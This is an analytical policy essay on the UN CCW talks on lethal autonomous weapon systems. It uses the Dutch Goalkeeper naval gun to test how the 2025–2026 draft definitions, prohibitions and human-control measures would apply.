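The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued them under the heading of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a text. Delegations' proposals range from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest mandate, which the CCW (2025) restated in a meeting report, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument"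 without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, under its first three-year mandate. He steered the work with a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The Netherlands built Goalkeeper and still relies on it, but his role was not to speak for the Dutch navy.

Goalkeeper seems to be mentioned more in The Hague than at the CCW talks in Geneva. Hoekstra and Ollongren named it in their 2022 letter to the Dutch parliament. Germany, Ireland and South Korea did not mention it when they debated the general wording of the definition in the GGE's final week. Writers often use Phalanx as their example of this kind of gun, as Boulanin and Verbruggen did. The rest of this section mostly discusses Goalkeeper as one of a class.

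### Four arguments from one gun

People draw at least four conclusions from weapons like Goalkeeper, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The Dutch ministers argued that a total ban would go too far. Navies have long relied on guns like Goalkeeper as a last defence against missiles, and even critics of autonomous weapons mostly do not object to them. PAX said in 2023 that such systems had raised far fewer concerns.

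Long use doesn't prove much by itself, though. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before more than 120 states signed a treaty against them in 1997. Goalkeeper differs from a mine in its usual target, so the case for keeping the gun has to rest on that rather than its age. This case also has fewer opponents than one might expect. In a submission to the United Nations, the Netherlands asked for an explicit ban only on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and for regulation of the rest. In a session recorded in the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called this "two-tier approach" the essential logic of the GGE's text.

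Hoekstra and Ollongren went further and wanted a definition that leaves Goalkeeper out, which would give navies certainty. But it is hard to find a test that excludes Goalkeeper without also excluding many other weapons. "Defensive" describes how a crew uses a gun, and the same gun can fire at a boat. A test based on what a weapon is "designed to" do could encourage manufacturers to understate its purpose. In September 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged states to keep the definition broad. A year later Germany also said it should be broader rather than too narrow, and Ireland warned that design-based wording would open a loophole, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript.

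The precedent is more constructive as a model of the conditions under which an autonomous weapon is acceptable. Goalkeeper attacks objects close to the ship, within seconds, and usually with few civilians nearby. The AIV and CAVV built their 2022 list of conditions from features like these. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar position without starting from the gun. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and lists missiles as the first example. This argument is the most useful of the four because it explains why people accept the gun, which helps in judging whether to accept the next weapon.

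Watts and Bode are more pessimistic. They argue that each automatic system that navies and armies accept makes a smaller human role look normal. The Dutch plan to replace Goalkeeper is a mild example. Visser told parliament that the successor would be under meaningful human control, reasoning in part that Goalkeeper already works the same way. The successor does the same job against the same threats, so the standard has hardly fallen yet. The worry would be much more serious if a minister said the same about a drone that hunts vehicles for hours over a city. The Goalkeeper precedent would not support that claim, but a minister could still cite it and say that "we have used autonomous weapons for decades."

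### When the target is not a missile

In 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of independent researchers, described one system that intercepts incoming munitions and another that also strikes back at the place they came from.

Interception and counter-strike could share a radar and much of their software, and both could count as defence. But an incoming shell has nobody in it and follows a path that shows where it is going, while the place it came from has a crew and perhaps a street of houses. The attackers may also have left by the time the return fire lands. A counter-strike is less urgent, too, because the shell already in the air is the immediate threat to life. Full automation is hard to avoid in interception, but that doesn't justify it for the counter-strike.

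Goalkeeper can be classed with the interceptor as long as it fires only at missiles. But its listed targets also include aircraft and fast surface vessels, and the usual limits begin to fail for those targets. The table is based on the assumption that Goalkeeper sorts objects by path and speed, as air defence systems generally do.

| Target | People aboard | Military by nature | Can path and speed identify it? |
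|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | No | Yes | Usually; little else flies so fast and low at a ship |
| Crewed military aircraft | Yes | Yes | Poorly; friendly and civilian aircraft can move in similar ways |
| Speedboat | Usually | Only if it is a naval craft | Poorly; a harmless boat may also approach at speed |
| Person | – | A person is not an object | No |

"Military by nature" is a legal term for objects such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are used. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A fishing boat loaded with explosives also becomes a target through its use. It is a lawful target during the attack, but a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would not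 allow them to engage it.

A military aircraft passes the ICRC's test, which concerns what an object is. Goalkeeper probably identifies targets by how they move, so it may not be able to tell a military aircraft from a civilian one. Movement almost always identifies a sea-skimming missile correctly, but it is less reliable for aircraft, so the crew has to compensate through the gun's settings.

Aircraft and boats also leave more time to respond than a Mach 2 missile does, so the case for letting the gun act alone against them is weaker. The risk of a mistake is also higher with these targets.

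None of the reasons for accepting Goalkeeper applies to a weapon that targets people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The question of surrender doesn't arise when Goalkeeper fires at a missile.

### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was a draft, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole did. It is short enough to apply to Goalkeeper line by line.

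In the draft's general description, a LAWS is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Goalkeeper does this in automatic mode. The word "can" means the draft also covers the gun when it is waiting for an operator's approval, because it is still able to perform those tasks without a human.

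It would be strange to exempt Goalkeeper from the rules because it only checks whether something is moving like a missile and doesn't really "identify" one. Weapons would then escape the rules more easily the less information they had about their targets.

Under subparagraph A of the draft, a system remains a LAWS even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The AIV and CAVV may be right that such a gun makes no decisions and only carries out human-defined rules, but that does not affect whether it is a LAWS under the draft.

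Under subparagraph B, a system remains a LAWS even if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. So Goalkeeper isn't excluded just because its normal target is a missile.

Under subparagraph C, the description is without prejudice to later changes, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". This is the only clause that could allow Goalkeeper to be excluded. It names no system and guarantees no exclusion, so a state that wanted an exemption would still need all the other states to agree.

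### What the group adopted in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the definition, now paragraph 25, had changed. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked. The United Nations published a machine-generated transcript of that meeting, which is not an official record but is quite clear on Goalkeeper's position.

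In den Bosch stressed the words "is capable of" and said that a system's intended purpose and main job do not affect whether the definition covers it. The group had considered wording based on purpose and rejected it. A navy therefore cannot exclude Goalkeeper from paragraph 25 by pointing out that it is a defensive weapon.

The one new exception is in the second sentence of subparagraph A, which excludes systems aimed at a specific target or "specific group of targets". Several states disliked it. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, and backed a Brazilian amendment to address this. Bangladesh preferred the wording "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had picked each one.

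In den Bosch reads the exception narrowly. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, and the example was a particular formation that they had identified. The exception doesn't apply if they set only a class of targets and the system chooses among them. Goalkeeper's crew sets a class, such as incoming missiles, and the gun chooses among the targets in it.

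A lawyer could still argue that people had identified something like a group of targets if a ship's long-range radar showed four approaching missiles and the commander switched Goalkeeper to automatic to deal with those four. But the gun would have engaged a fifth missile just as readily, and In den Bosch's emphasis on capability counts against judging the weapon by its most closely supervised use.

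South Korea had wanted the opening description to mention lethal force. This would hardly have excluded Goalkeeper, because a 30 mm cannon that can engage crewed aircraft and boats can clearly kill people.

The chair's statement is an interpretation, and a later meeting could depart from it. But no delegation objected when In den Bosch invited comments. Only Turkey took the floor. It began by saying it would not talk about paragraph 25, but added that the paragraph is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

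In 2022 two Dutch ministers warned against a definition broad enough to cover Goalkeeper, and four years later a Dutch chair read out an interpretation that covers it. The Netherlands could accept this because meeting the definition no longer implied a ban. When the AIV and CAVV wrote their definition in 2015, calling a weapon autonomous came close to condemning it, whereas in the GGE's text it means only that certain rules apply.

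### Covered, but probably not prohibited

The December draft would prohibit LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, or that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law. It would also prohibit using any LAWS whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. A gun like Goalkeeper, with a range of a few kilometres, fixed rules and usually uncrewed targets, should pass, at least over open sea. In a crowded strait, the prohibition on use could apply, because the gun might threaten aircraft and ships that the crew had not allowed for.

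For lawful systems the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it.

| Measure in the December draft | Goalkeeper in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | The commander decides whether to activate it |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The area is small; the crew decides the duration and some of the targets |
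| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | It does not learn, so this is easy to meet |
| Deactivation in a timely manner | The crew can stop it, though perhaps not before the first burst |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The perimeter moves with the ship; the rest depends on the crew |

The size of the magazine limits the gun to about 10 engagements at 120 rounds each, or 85 at 14 rounds each. The small area the gun endangers moves with the ship, about 37 km in an hour at 20 knots, so settings that were correct may be wrong a few hours later.

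Under another provision, states should review modifications that significantly affect how an existing LAWS identifies, selects and engages targets. This would have mattered during the Dutch upgrade, because new software that helps a gun switch faster from one target to the next would be a reasonable candidate for review.

The September report kept much of this structure, but delegations bargained hard over its measures. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had forced important deletions and changes at the last minute. One paragraph lost in the bargaining, already missing from the chair's draft of 3 September, dealt with manufacturing and related matters. Its December version would have had states refrain from making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the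 law. It would probably not have stopped the Dutch sales of used ships with Goalkeeper aboard, because those guns can comply.

Turkey's statement on the last evening comes closest to Goalkeeper's case. It concerned paragraph 36D, which appears to continue the rule that a system must not change its own mission parameters. Turkey said for the record that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

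Turkey's wording very nearly describes a ship with its Goalkeeper switched on, but Turkey was only stating its own understanding, which no other state has to share. That reading probably makes little difference for Goalkeeper, because the gun cannot rewrite its parameters. It would matter more for a weapon that adapts during use and whose owner also describes its function as self-protection.

One of the two provisions the ICRC wanted to add to the draft would prohibit LAWS that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The rule would not cover Goalkeeper, because its target profiles represent missiles, aircraft and vessels. A crewed aircraft has people inside, but the gun detects the aircraft rather than the people.

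The other provision would restrict LAWS to military objectives by nature. Goalkeeper could still do its main job but would lose part of its secondary one, the automatic engagement of civilian-type boats. This loss is modest when an operator can deal with the boats manually, but it is more serious for a navy that expects twenty explosive speedboats at once, because one operator can't aim at them all.

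The United States handles the same problem through procedure. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The January 2023 version exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. Goalkeeper would fit that description closely if it were American. Such a gun is still an autonomous weapon under the directive and needs testing and legal review.

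This is a neater solution than the old Dutch one because the exemption depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and who supervises it. Accepting a ship's gun therefore doesn't justify accepting a weapon that roams. But the exemption is only national policy, and the department can change it without consulting the other states in the CCW talks.

### Two more years

The GGE's report has no legal force of its own. The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what should happen next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said states should choose their own forms of human control.

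The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) wrote that Russia was the country that refused it, and that the instrument's legal status is unsettled. It could become a binding protocol or something much weaker. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

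Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Under the September text, Goalkeeper falls into the second group. The Netherlands or another owner could still ask for an exclusion under subparagraph C, but every party would have to agree. Because the parties must draft the instrument by consensus, any of them can also block a text that would ban Goalkeeper.
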